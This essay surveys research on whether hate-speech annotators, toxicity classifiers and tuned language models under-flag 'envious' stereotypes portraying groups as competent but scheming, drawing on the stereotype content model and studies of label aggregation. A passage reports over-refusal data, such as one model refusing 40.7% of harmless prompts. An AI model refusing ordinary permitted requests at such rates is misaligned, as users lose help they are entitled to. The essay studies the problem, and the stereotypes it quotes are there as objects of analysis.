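# Do raters and safety filters miss stereotypes about groups seen as powerful?

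## What the claim says, and how a judgement becomes a filter

Social media companies, news sites and AI developers use both people and software to find hateful text. The people, called annotators or raters, label posts as hateful or harmless. Software trained on these labels then checks far more text than staff could read. Researchers have asked for years whether this system protects some groups better than others. One such question is whether it misses stereotypes that portray a group as capable but lacking good will.

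An annotator who flags a post saying that some group is stupid and dirty might not flag one saying that the group is clever and secretly runs things. The second post accuses a whole people of a conspiracy, but "clever" is a compliment, and the post contains no slur or threat.

Psychologists sort stereotypes by warmth (how well-meaning a group seems) and competence (how able it seems to carry out its intentions). They call a stereotype envious when it portrays a group as competent but cold, and contemptuous when it portrays the group as neither competent nor warm. Envious stereotypes are mostly about high-status groups, which people believe, rightly or wrongly, to have prestige, wealth or influence. The hypothesis is that annotators, classifiers and language models flag envious stereotypes less often than other hateful content. The studies that come closest to testing it have conflicting results.

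The written rules don't settle the matter in advance either. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the rulebook for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, bars calling any group with a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability, stupid or dirty. It puts those insults in the milder of two tiers and claims that Jewish people control financial, political or media institutions in the more severe one. The rulebook therefore treats one envious stereotype as more severe than these contemptuous insults. But its open-ended list of examples names the control stereotype only for Jewish people, so a moderator who sees the same accusation against another group has to decide whether it belongs on the list.

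### From an annotator's answer to a label

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text and found that the creators of 73 had searched for posts by keyword or hashtag. Such a search can miss encoded content, which attacks a group without naming it openly, so annotators never see it. The survey also notes that antisemitic conspiracy theories often use coded accusations of global control instead of slurs, and that earlier conceptions of hate speech have overlooked this covert hate.

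Usually several annotators read each post, and the dataset's makers combine their answers into one label. In 48 of the datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the makers used a simple majority. In 27 they brought in additional annotators, in eight they settled disputes in meetings, and in nine they discarded disputed posts. If envious stereotypes divide annotators more than slurs do, discarding disputed posts disproportionately removes those stereotypes.

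Even a "majority" can be defined in different ways. In Civil Comments, a large archive of comments from news sites, most comments have four annotators. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) counts a comment as toxic when at least half of its annotators say so, so a two-two split is enough. Google's Perspective API, for years the standard tool for scoring the toxicity of text, was trained on vote shares instead. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten people rated each training comment, and if six out of ten called it toxic, its label was 0.6.

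Keeping only the majority label discards a lot of disagreement. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training portion. If three annotators answer a yes-or-no question and only one finds a post hateful, it enters the training data with the same harmless label as a post that none of them found hateful.

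Members of a small group can hardly ever win such a vote. If they make up 2% of the annotator pool and each post goes to three annotators chosen at random, they will form a majority on about one post in 850. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) addresses this problem, in which a majority label can hide that the people a statement targets disagree with everyone else about whether it does harm.

### From labels to classifiers and tuned models

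A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a text a score, commonly between 0 and 1. To train one, engineers feed it a labelled post, compare its score with the label, and adjust the program's internal numbers to reduce the difference. They repeat this over thousands or millions of posts. Nothing in this process checks whether the labels are right. The operator then picks a threshold, and the filter flags any text that scores above it.

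Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language model for such work, on HateXplain's majority labels. It matched the label on about 80% of the posts where annotators had agreed and about 58% of the disputed ones. When it mislabelled posts where annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its confidence still averaged 0.71. Training on each label's share of the votes did not significantly improve accuracy on the disputed posts, and giving each annotator a separate output lowered it. Some of the gap between agreed and disputed posts is unavoidable, because another three annotators might well have labelled a disputed post differently. Three votes per post are also too few to tell careless reading from a real difference of opinion.

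What annotators are asked matters as much as how their answers are counted. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive others out of the conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the annotation scheme let either half of that definition suffice. They add that a Perspective score does not measure how severe a text is or how many people would object to it, and that researchers chose their thresholds study by study. A politely worded post about a group's hidden power need not be rude and may draw readers in, so a toxicity classifier could correctly pass it under this definition, though whether the post counts as "unreasonable" depends on the reader. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, but the published research will still include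 studies that used it.

Language models pick up judgements by more routes. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, and some remove whatever a classifier flags as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 29 papers that used the classifier Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models, so anything it misses could affect both a model's training text and how researchers later evaluate the model.

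Developers then tune the language model. In preference tuning, people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing answers see nothing wrong with one that repeats an envious stereotype, the reward model plausibly will not learn to score it lower. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that preference tuning hides disagreement among raters, as majority labels do, but they did not test this hypothesis.

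Developers also tune models on written rules. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude models directly in training, both to produce synthetic examples and to rank responses. Here the crowd's judgement matters less than whether the drafters thought of envious stereotypes and how a model applies a general principle to a case the document never mentions.

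Language models now do some of the labelling, and they introduce errors of their own. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, label 1.25 million news comments that already had human labels. Among the comments that people called harmless, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human annotator flagged 6% and 10%. The model labelled a sentence recommending that "you" read an awesome article as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Human labels don't explain the size of that effect, so when a tuned model treats two kinds of text differently, the cause may be something other than human labels.

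### Misses, false alarms and refusals

A filter can err in two directions. A false negative is a harmful text that it passes as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless text that it flags. The corresponding rates have different denominators:

- false negative rate = harmful texts passed ÷ all harmful texts
- false positive rate = harmless texts flagged ÷ all harmless texts

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, uses a high false negative rate as the sign of under-moderation and a high false positive rate as the sign of over-moderation. Both can happen to the same group. For example, a service may allow veiled attacks on a religious minority and also block the minority's own posts about its holidays.

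A tuned model has to respond to requests as well as classify them, and it can either refuse or comply. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, divided compliance into safe and unsafe and measured 21 models with openly available weights. They found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the share of harmless prompts a model refused and how often it answered toxic ones unsafely. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless prompts and answered 29.71% of toxic ones unsafely, while Airavata-7B, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still answered 11.70% of toxic ones unsafely. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to measure how well a model protects anybody. It also misses cases where a model handles a bad request correctly without refusing, which OpenAI's (2025) published rules for model behaviour allow by providing for "refusal or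 safe completion" in certain categories.

### Four links

The claim needs four things to hold together.

1. Envious stereotypes have a distinct content: ability, wealth, scheming, control.
2. People judge that content less harmful than other hateful content.
3. Their labels carry the judgement, and it survives aggregation.
4. Classifiers and tuned models inherit it from the labels.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, including the one about content. The rulebook that lists the stereotype that Jewish people secretly hold power also lists comparisons of Jewish people to rats, which are plainly contemptuous. If real posts mix the two, annotators will flag them for the rat comparison, and researchers won't learn how they judge the claim about power by itself. People may also find an accusation of secret power more alarming than an insult, not less.

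Labels can also differ from annotators' private judgement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. Annotators who were asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed 74% of the time on average. Those given detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time, and those given only a short definition agreed 72.5% of the time, no better than the first group. Detailed rules can therefore override annotators' private views, including a tolerance for envious stereotypes, if the rules cover those stereotypes, but a one-line definition probably won't.

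A classifier may also fail to inherit its annotators' judgements. The five services in *Lost in Moderation* relied heavily on group names to predict hate speech. A classifier that reacts to the word "Jewish" will flag many posts containing it, whether or not they are envious, so its annotators' leniency may not show in the output. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) followed one body of posts from individual answers through majority labels to trained classifiers. Individual annotators flagged more for groups they saw as competent, but in the majority labels of the full dataset, higher competence was associated with fewer hate labels.

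A classifier might also miss envious stereotypes because they contain few of the words it has learned to associate with hate, even if every annotator had judged them severely. Showing that a filter misses such posts therefore does not show that lenient labels caused it to miss them.

### A miss by whose standard?

Under-flagging means missing harmful content about one group more often than comparable content about another. To count misses, a researcher needs to know which posts are harmful, and usually relies on the annotators' aggregated labels. But if annotators label envious stereotypes harmless, a classifier that copies them perfectly will have no false negatives, so its false-negative rate won't show the bias. A test therefore needs a standard from outside the labels, and researchers have three to choose from.

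A written policy is the easiest to check, because anyone can read rules such as Meta's and ask whether a moderator applied them. But a policy reflects what its drafters had in mind. If they left out a stereotype, a moderator who allows it has not misapplied the policy.

Another standard is the judgement of the people targeted. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 texts about eight American groups, three from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. When the text concerned Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. When it concerned Jewish people, women or LGBTQ+ people, outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none. Asian and Jewish Americans are both familiar targets of stereotypes that grant competence, yet outsiders differed from members in opposite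 directions on the two groups. This is evidence against a simple rule that outsiders overlook attacks on groups they see as able, but it is weak because the original posts were machine-written and the researchers balanced them by group, not by type of stereotype.

Members of a targeted group are not neutral judges of abuse either. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3% of abusive comments aimed at their own side and 49.4% of equivalent comments aimed at the other. Members may flag more because they know things outsiders don't, or because they are loyal to their group, and the number of flags alone is not enough to distinguish the two. Members also differ among themselves, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that comparing insiders with outsiders hides those differences.

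In a matched-sentence test, a researcher writes one sentence, changes only the name of the group, and compares the scores. Any difference must come from the name, so no one has to judge how harmful the sentence is. This is the cleanest of the three tests for whether a filter treats groups differently, but it keeps the stereotype fixed, and the claim is largely about what happens when the stereotype changes. "Stupid and dirty" and "clever and secretly runs things" can never be matched sentences, and no one has a scale for showing that they are equally bad.

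The standards can give contradictory results for the same post. Suppose someone writes that immigrants from a certain country are clever and secretly run the city's banks, and a filter lets it through. A moderator who reads Meta's list narrowly finds no violation, because the list names the control stereotype only for Jewish people. A stricter colleague might call the post an allegation of dishonesty, which the rules prohibit. Two out of three immigrants from that country call the post harmful, so by their judgement the filter missed it. A researcher swaps in another country, the filter passes that version too, and the matched test shows equal treatment. Now suppose the filter flags the sentence when it names Jewish people and passes it for everyone else. The matched test shows unequal treatment, but the moderator who reads the list narrowly thinks the filter is following the policy.

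### Why the denominator matters

Even when the standard is settled, a careless choice of denominator can create a false gap between groups. Suppose there are 1,000 posts about each of two groups, with 200 hateful posts about group A and 50 about group B, and the filter misses 30% of the hateful posts in both cases. Measured against all posts, the filter misses 6% for group A and 1.5% for group B.

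| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hateful posts | 200 | 50 |
| Hateful posts missed | 60 | 15 |
| Missed, as a share of hateful posts | 30% | 30% |
| Missed, as a share of all posts | 6% | 1.5% |

In the last row, the filter looks four times worse for group A than for group B, but only because group A attracts more hate. Hateful posts about the two groups are equally likely to get through. The same measure can also hide a real failure. If the filter missed all 50 hateful posts about group B, the misses would be 5% of all posts about B, still below A's 6%.

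In their study of trained classifiers, Davani and colleagues divide the number of missed hateful posts by the number of all posts that mention a group. A group that attracts little hate will tend to have a low ratio, even if the classifier misses most of that hate. Their false negative figures therefore depend on both the classifier and the make-up of the dataset, and cannot by themselves confirm or refute under-flagging.

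Counting flags instead of misses has a related problem. In the example, assuming no false positives, the filter flags 140 posts about group A and 35 about group B. The true shares of hateful posts are 20% and 5%, a gap of 15 percentage points, but the flagged shares are 14% and 3.5%, a gap of 10.5. Yue and Vance prove, for comments at different places in a thread, that when a labeller's error rates are the same everywhere, the gap it reports equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the share of toxic texts it catches and the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. The same algebra applies to groups. As long as the labeller flags toxic texts at a higher rate than harmless ones, uniform errors shrink a gap, and only errors that differ between the groups can create or reverse one.

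Al Hasan and Biswas calculate each group's refusal rate separately for harmless and toxic prompts, then average the two with the same weights for every group. This prevents a group's refusal rate from looking higher just because the group appears mostly in toxic prompts. The correction changed some figures by as much as 2.16 percentage points. However, it requires knowing which prompts are toxic, and whether an envious stereotype counts as toxic is disputed.

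## Warmth, competence, status and power

The idea of an envious stereotype comes from the stereotype content model, which Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues set out in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002). They argued that a compliment to a group is often part of the prejudice against it. For example, calling a group hardworking but cold explains its success and justifies resenting it for that success. Psychologists had previously mostly treated prejudice as dislike across the board, so a compliment to a group looked like evidence against it.

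In *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008) argue that people judge strangers by warmth and competence because both indicate how much help or harm to expect. The two judgements also affect each other. The paper describes a 1946 experiment in which Solomon Asch described a capable person to participants. They pictured someone wise if the description included the word "warm", and someone sly if it included "cold" instead.

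According to the model, people judge a group's competence by its perceived status and its warmth by whether it seems to compete with them. They assume that a group with good jobs, money and degrees must be competent, though its success could have come from luck or inheritance. They see a group as cold if it seems to take resources or influence from people like them. Poor groups can also look like competitors, because taxpayers fund their benefits.

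| Stereotype | Perceived status | Seen as a competitor? | Typical emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and warm | High | No | Admiration, pride |
| Competent but cold (envious) | High | Yes | Envy, jealousy |
| Incompetent but warm (paternalistic) | Low | No | Pity, sympathy |
| Incompetent and cold (contemptuous) | Low | Yes | Contempt, disgust, anger |

In the first full test, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups. The groups' average status and competence ratings correlated at 0.98 among the students and 0.97 among the others. Correlations this close to 1 suggest that the two sets of questions may have measured the same thing. Fiske and colleagues reply that having a prestigious job and being competent are different concepts, even if people infer one from the other. Groups seen as more competitive were rated as less warm, but this link was weaker. The correlations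 were −0.68 and −0.53 across group averages, but only −0.22 and −0.11 within a typical individual's answers.

An experiment with an invented immigrant group supports the idea that status affects perceived competence and competition affects perceived warmth. Students who read that the group's members had prestigious jobs at home expected Americans to see them as more competent, but no warmer. Students who read that the group took power and resources from others expected Americans to see it as less warm, but no less competent. The results for emotions fitted the predictions less well, because low-status competitors should have drawn the most contempt but drew less than high-status competitors. Most answers about contempt stayed near the middle of the scale, so the students may have been reluctant to admit to it. Still, people may also feel contempt for a group they envy.

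### Where groups stand in surveys

The best-known American figures come from a telephone survey of 571 adults, published in 2007. Each person rated four groups out of a list of 20, on scales from 1 to 5. W. W. Norton's *The Stereotype Content Model*, a textbook chapter, plots the averages, and these are approximate readings:

| Group | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Rich people | 4.0 | 2.5 |
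| Asians | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Jews | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| White people | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Black professionals | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Christians | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Elderly people | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Disabled people | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Feminists | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Arabs | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Poor Black people | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Welfare recipients | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Homeless people | 2.1 | 2.3 |

"Cold" is a relative term. Jews score 3.1 for warmth, about the middle of the scale and level with poor Black people. The two groups differ in competence, by 1.3 points. Among the Massachusetts students, the envied groups were rated significantly warmer on average than the groups that drew contempt (3.12 against 2.66).

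The boundaries between the four types are also less firm than the labels make them seem. Feminists clustered with Jews and Asians in 2002 but with the low-competence groups in the later survey, although respondents still rated them 0.8 points more competent than warm. In early studies, Black people as a single category were in the middle of the map. When the researchers asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people, the professionals clustered with the envied groups, and poor Black people clustered with poor white people and welfare recipients. A study that uses a single position for "Black people" therefore averages two very different stereotypes.

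A group's position can also change over time. Cuddy and colleagues note that nineteenth-century Americans saw the Chinese migrants who built the railways as animal labourers, neither able nor trustworthy. The stereotype of the excessively competent technical expert came with later migrants. Positions also depend on who is answering. Outside the United States, 19 of 20 samples produced both an envied and a pitied cluster. The exception was a sample of Muslim Israelis, who placed Jews among the warm and competent.

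In all these surveys, respondents are told to report how society views a group and to leave out their own opinions. This encourages candour, but it means the map records stereotypes people know about. An annotator can know that others think a group is cold without believing it.

### Who gets help, who gets hurt

In 2007 Cuddy, Fiske and Glick extended the model from beliefs about groups to how people treat them. Their BIAS map (behaviours from intergroup affect and stereotypes) distinguishes active treatment, which takes deliberate effort, from passive treatment, which doesn't. Active harm includes insults, harassment and violence, and passive harm includes neglect and exclusion. Active help means assisting or defending a group. Passive help means tolerating its members because it is convenient, for example by buying from their shops.

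A group's perceived warmth is supposed to determine how people actively treat it, and its perceived competence how they passively treat it. People would therefore be expected to help elderly people but also ignore them, and to both attack and neglect homeless people. They would be expected to cooperate with an envied group as long as it suits them, and to be hostile at other times.

The telephone survey supported most of this. Groups with higher warmth ratings got more active help (a correlation of 0.73) and less active harm (−0.55). Groups with higher competence ratings got more passive help (0.77) and less passive harm (−0.68). But respondents were again describing how Americans in general behave. Across groups, envy correlated only weakly with active harm (0.22, not statistically significant), while contempt correlated strongly with it (0.93). A follow-up study found that envy led to active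 harm through anger.

Since insults and epithets count as active harm, the BIAS map suggests that people will write hateful posts about envied groups. The map does not cover whether other readers will recognise those posts as hateful, so evidence for it does not support the hypothesis that annotators miss them.

Cuddy and colleagues summarise a theory by Peter Glick, one of the model's creators, about when people stop tolerating an envied minority and attack it. In calm times the minority is useful, because its members trade or lend money, and even people who dislike them do business with them. When a war is lost or the economy collapses, the causes are complex and even experts disagree about them, but people who share the misfortune want an explanation and a remedy. Blaming a group supplies both, as long as the group seems both able and willing to cause a disaster. That rules out groups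 that people think are helpless, so they suspect a successful minority that they already distrust.

This reverses an older view that frustrated people pick on the weak and vulnerable. Glick's main case is Nazi Germany, where propaganda blamed a Jewish conspiracy for both the defeat of 1918 and the economic collapse. Public outrage made the Nazis halt their official programme of killing disabled people, but few Germans protested on behalf of the Jews, whom many had come to regard as a powerful enemy. Glick's followers can also point to the Tutsi in Rwanda, another high-status minority blamed for a country's economic troubles.

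The evidence is historical, so it can't be tested by experiment. Envy also doesn't explain every victim, since the Nazis murdered Roma too, whom few Germans envied. But if Glick is right about scapegoats, the compliment in an envious stereotype makes the accusation credible. An annotator who rates a conspiracy post as less harmful because it calls a group "clever" would then be treating the most dangerous part of the post as a mitigating factor.

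### Four things that "powerful" can mean

People who say that filters neglect attacks on "powerful" groups may be referring to competence, status, actual power (control over resources that other people need), or just a belief that the group has such control.

Cuddy and colleagues assume that status and power usually go together. In image theory, a related account from political psychology, they are separate judgements. The 2002 questionnaire can't show which account is better, because none of its three status questions is about power. The word appears only in the competition scale, in an item about whether more power for the group would mean less for "people like me". So a high competence score doesn't show that people think a group is powerful.

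Jews are the clearest case of a group believed to have power without actually having it. The Nazis attributed control of world events to German Jews while stripping them of their rights and then murdering them. Asian Americans are mostly not believed to be powerful. The "model minority" stereotype portrays them as diligent and successful but too reserved. Cuddy and colleagues describe six studies in which Lin and colleagues developed a scale of anti-Asian stereotypes and tested it in an actual encounter. People rejected Asian Americans because they saw them as unsociable, not because they saw them as too competent.

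The rich have a lot of actual power, and among the groups that the Massachusetts students rated as more competent than warm, they had the widest gap, at 1.7 points. But they are a poor test of the hypothesis because hate-speech rules don't generally protect wealth. A moderator who allows a post about greedy millionaires has therefore made no mistake.

Men hold most of the senior jobs in government and business, and like Jews, they are traditionally stereotyped as competent but not warm. But Glick describes a minority of outsiders whom a majority might suspect of plotting, and men are not such a minority. A finding about posts attacking men may therefore not carry over to posts attacking Jews.

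White people are harder to classify. Cuddy and colleagues list them with the groups that Americans see as both competent and warm, but W. W. Norton's plot of the same survey puts them among the groups seen as competent but cold. Their warmth and competence scores differ by half a point. Researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same hate-speech labels, depending on whether they count white people as admired or envied.

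In India, a caste can have power without having the highest status. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas used the term "dominant caste" for one that is numerous, owns land and has political influence in its area, even if it isn't at the top of the ritual ranking. The cross-cultural surveys cover 17 countries, none of them in South Asia, so the position of dominant castes on the warmth-competence map is a guess.

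### Are two dimensions enough?

Stereotypes cast both Jews and Asian Americans as competent but cold, though Jews are stereotyped as dishonest and plotting, and Asian Americans as keeping to themselves. In 2007 Leach, Ellemers and Barreto proposed splitting warmth into morality (honesty and trustworthiness) and sociability (friendliness). The original warmth scale had mixed the two. Of its four adjectives (tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere), only "sincere" is plainly about morality. Fiske has since accepted that warmth has both parts.

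The split matters for hate speech because "they are conspiring against us" is a much more serious accusation than "they are unfriendly". If annotators react to the first but not the second, a study that measures only warmth will average the two reactions and may find no effect.

Competence can also be divided, and later work by Abele and colleagues separates ability from assertiveness. Someone can call a group clever without claiming that it dominates others. The accusation of secret control combines ability, assertiveness and immorality, and annotators could be reacting to any of them.

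Koch and colleagues (2016) went further and objected that earlier researchers had found warmth and competence partly because they had asked about them. So they had people name groups and then arrange them by similarity, on whatever basis seemed natural. Two dimensions emerged: agency, meaning socioeconomic success, and beliefs, running from conservative to progressive. Communion, their term for something close to warmth, was not a separate dimension. People saw groups near the middle of the two dimensions as warmer and groups at the extremes as colder. This is the agency-beliefs-communion (ABC) model.

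On that view, the rich and the homeless both seem cold because both are far from average. It also gives hate-speech researchers a rival explanation for why annotators might go easy on attacks against some high-status group. The annotators may be responding to the group's presumed politics rather than its presumed ability.

Nicolas, Bai and Fiske's *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model* reports four studies, with 1,470 participants, in which people described groups in their own words. Their descriptions included the dimensions of the existing models, so those dimensions are not just a product of the questionnaires. They also included content that those models leave out.

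### The group and the sentence

The map describes each group's usual reputation, but a post may make a claim that has nothing to do with that reputation. For example, a post calling Jews stupid is contemptuous content about an envied group. A post accusing welfare recipients of cunningly exploiting the system is close to envious content, though the group usually draws contempt.

The hypothesis about annotators can therefore mean three things. Annotators may be lenient towards any attack on a group they see as competent, even a post that calls the group stupid. They may instead be lenient towards accusations of scheming and secret control, whichever group is accused. Or they may overlook such accusations only when they fit the group's reputation and so sound like common knowledge.

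Separating the effect of the group from the effect of the accusation requires a crossed design, with several accusations each made against several groups. If flagging depends on the group, annotators will flag all posts about Jews less often than the same posts about homeless people. If it depends on the accusation, they will flag conspiracy posts less often than insults for every group. Matched tests, which swap group names in a fixed sentence, vary only the group.

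Studies that link a target group's perceived competence to hate-speech labels, such as the one by Davani and colleagues, provide evidence about the first reading but little evidence about the second, because a group's score is the same whatever the post alleges. They also have fewer independent cases than their size suggests. A dataset of tens of thousands of posts about 20 groups has only 20 competence scores, and groups that differ in perceived competence also differ in many other ways.

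### Three ways to measure

Surveys are the most direct way to find a group's position, but the standard scales contain no negative adjectives. Researchers dropped these because respondents used them inconsistently. As a result, no one rates how sly or domineering a group is. Researchers instead infer the envious stereotype from a high score on words like "intelligent" and a lower score on words like "sincere".

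Word embeddings get a position from text. A program reads a large body of writing and gives each word a list of numbers, a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. To build a warmth axis, a researcher can average the vectors of warm words, average those of cold words, and subtract. In the simplest version, a group's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and that axis:

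warmth(group) = (g · a) ÷ (|g| × |a|), where g is the vector of the group's name and a = mean(warm words) − mean(cold words)

Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) defined axes of this kind for warmth and competence, and their results for common stereotypes compared well with the surveys. The method is inexpensive and doesn't depend on what respondents will admit. But associations between words don't show what writers are asserting. A group's name may lie near hostile words because people write hostile things about the group, or because they write about the hostility it suffers. A single vector for "Jews" also blends every use of the word, so it too measures the group's reputation rather than what a given post says.

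*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) introduced W&C-Sent, the first dataset to rate single sentences for warmth and competence. It has 1,633 pairs of a sentence and a target, mostly from Twitter posts about American politics. Between four and seven people rated how each sentence portrays its target, from −3 to +3, separately for trust, sociability and competence. Trust here is roughly the moral half of warmth.

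Readers can identify envious content. One post called Hillary Clinton a liar and a murderer, and annotators gave her −3 for trust and sociability but +1 for competence. Such posts were uncommon. Only 159 pairs had scores in different directions on different dimensions, and trust and competence had a correlation of 0.67. Authors who call someone dishonest mostly call them incompetent as well. If the same holds for hateful posts, purely envious ones will be scarce and researchers will have to search for them specifically. It may not hold, since 70% of the pairs concern three politicians and none concern Jews, Asians or the rich.

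Annotators agreed least about competence. Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence. This is probably because many insults don't mention the target's ability, so readers have to guess.

Language models had the same difficulty. Ayesh and colleagues tested six of them, along with BERTweet, a smaller model that they trained on part of the dataset. None got the exact rating right even half the time. With only three answers to choose from (low, neutral, high), they did much better on the two halves of warmth:

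| | Best accuracy, seven ratings | Best accuracy, three ratings | GPT-5.2, three ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43% | 86% | 81% |
| Sociability | 46% | 83% | 83% |
| Competence | 36% | 74% | 49% |

GPT-5.2 was the newest model tested, and its figures are for prompts without worked examples. Its 49% for competence is barely better than always answering "low", which would be right for about 47% of the whole dataset. Newer models may do better, but human disagreement limits how well any model can score against these labels.

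Envious and contemptuous posts both portray a group as cold, and they differ only in how competent they make the group seem. A researcher who uses a language model to sort hateful posts into these two types, or to score antisemitic texts, is therefore relying on competence, the dimension that the models in this test scored least accurately. Errors in scoring competence would put posts in the wrong category and could hide a real difference in how often annotators flag each type.

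## Why people may judge attacks on high-status groups less harmful

An annotator may rate an attack on a high-status group as less harmful without disliking the group. She may assume that its members won't mind, see them as culprits rather than victims, or take as a compliment something they consider prejudiced. Psychologists have studied all three reactions in experiments. The annotator may also believe, on principle, that mocking the powerful does less harm than mocking the weak.

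### Expecting the target not to mind

In July 2013 a CNN panel debated whether a slur for white Americans was as bad as one for Black Americans. In *The influence of target group status…*, Henry, Butler and Brandt (2014) asked whether the status of the target group helps explain why people find some slurs worse than others.

*What else can you expect from a Crappo?* (2014), a summary in the British Psychological Society's magazine *The Psychologist*, describes two studies. In one, more than 200 college students named the most offensive word they could think of for each of 15 groups, then rated how offensive each word was and how much status each group had in American society. Men, European Americans, straight people and "highly intelligent people" averaged about 8.5 out of 9 for status, and the words for them scored between 3 and 6 on an 11-point scale of offensiveness. African Americans,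 Arab Americans, Latinos, gay people, obese people and people with mental illnesses or disabilities averaged below 5 for status, and the words for them scored between 7 and 9 for offensiveness.

This correlation doesn't show that status is the cause, because real slurs have histories. A slur for Black Americans reminds people of slavery and segregation, which also help explain why Americans see the group as lower in status. English may also have fewer vicious words for straight people.

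In one experiment, more than 250 people read about the "creative developers" at an imaginary company. The developers had either high pay, good benefits, three-day weekends and a lot of influence, or low pay, no benefits, weekend shifts and no influence. Participants then imagined someone in payroll complaining that a developer had failed to understand something and calling him a made-up slur. Those who had read about low-status developers found the slur significantly more offensive. They also expected the developer to feel angrier, more insulted and worse about himself, and this expectation explained at least part of the difference.

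The experiment is good evidence that status affects how bad an insult seems, because neither the group nor the word had a history. It is less clear which aspect of status mattered, since the high-status developers were also richer and better rested. The evidence that expected feelings explain the effect is also weaker, because Henry and colleagues measured those expectations but did not manipulate them. People who have already decided that a word is offensive will naturally expect it to hurt.

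The main difficulty for the hypothesis about envious stereotypes is that the person in payroll mocked a developer for not understanding something. That is close to a contemptuous insult, even when the target has high status, and a well-paid developer can probably laugh it off. An accusation that the developers were secretly running the company for their own benefit might have the opposite result, because their influence would make it believable. The experiment is therefore evidence that people judge attacks on high-status groups leniently in general, but it has little bearing on accusations of scheming. None of the high-status groups mentioned in The Psychologist is a minority commonly suspected of plotting, either.

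If annotators' judgments depend on how they expect the targeted group to feel, this should affect toxicity labels more than hate-speech labels given under detailed rules. To apply Perspective's definition of toxicity, annotators have to predict whether a comment would drive others away, and they may predict that a prosperous group will not be bothered. They don't have to make that prediction when asked whether a post attacks people for their religion.

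### Culprits and victims

A different explanation draws on *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009), which distinguishes the moral agent, who does something good or bad, from the moral patient, who receives it. A thief is an agent, and the person he robs is a patient. Gray and Wegner argue that people treat these roles as exclusive and lasting, so anyone they see as an agent seems less capable of suffering.

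In one of the paper's seven main studies, participants imagined 14 people stepping barefoot on a piece of glass. The list included Hitler, Mother Teresa, an orphan and a high-school teacher. The more blame or praise a person deserved, the less pain participants thought that person would feel, with a correlation of −0.67. In another study, participants saw a series of pairs of people and divided three pain-causing pills between the two people in each pair. They gave the most to a serial killer, but also gave more to the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa than to ordinary people. One participant commented about the Dalai Lama, "With all he's done, I figure he can take the pain."

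Gray and Wegner found that power alone did not lead people to think someone feels less pain. They gave 103 participants a story in which Jeffrey persuades Michael to do something, and then both men trip and scrape their hands. When Jeffrey had persuaded Michael to leave a restaurant without paying, participants thought Jeffrey felt less pain than Michael. When he had persuaded Michael to book particular flights, they saw no difference in the men's pain, although they rated Jeffrey's behaviour as about equally intentional in both stories.

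Another test compared Michael, a chief executive who had worked his way up from the mail room, with Jeffrey, a nursing-home worker who secretly enjoyed hurting people. Participants rated Michael as more powerful and dominant, and Jeffrey as more capable of evil. A separate group of 35 people guessed which man a murderer was more likely to kill, and they tended to choose Michael. This question is an imperfect measure, since people may assume that a psychopath like Jeffrey can protect himself. Still, both tests suggest that power alone doesn't make someone seem less like a victim.

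If that is right, typecasting would explain leniency towards attacks on a group seen as competent only when they portray the group as a wrongdoer. Accusing the group of a conspiracy does this, but calling it stupid doesn't. A reader who believes the accusation may find it harder to think of the group as the injured party, and so judge the post more leniently. A reader who rejects it could instead see the post's author as the culprit and the group as the victim, and perhaps judge the post more severely.

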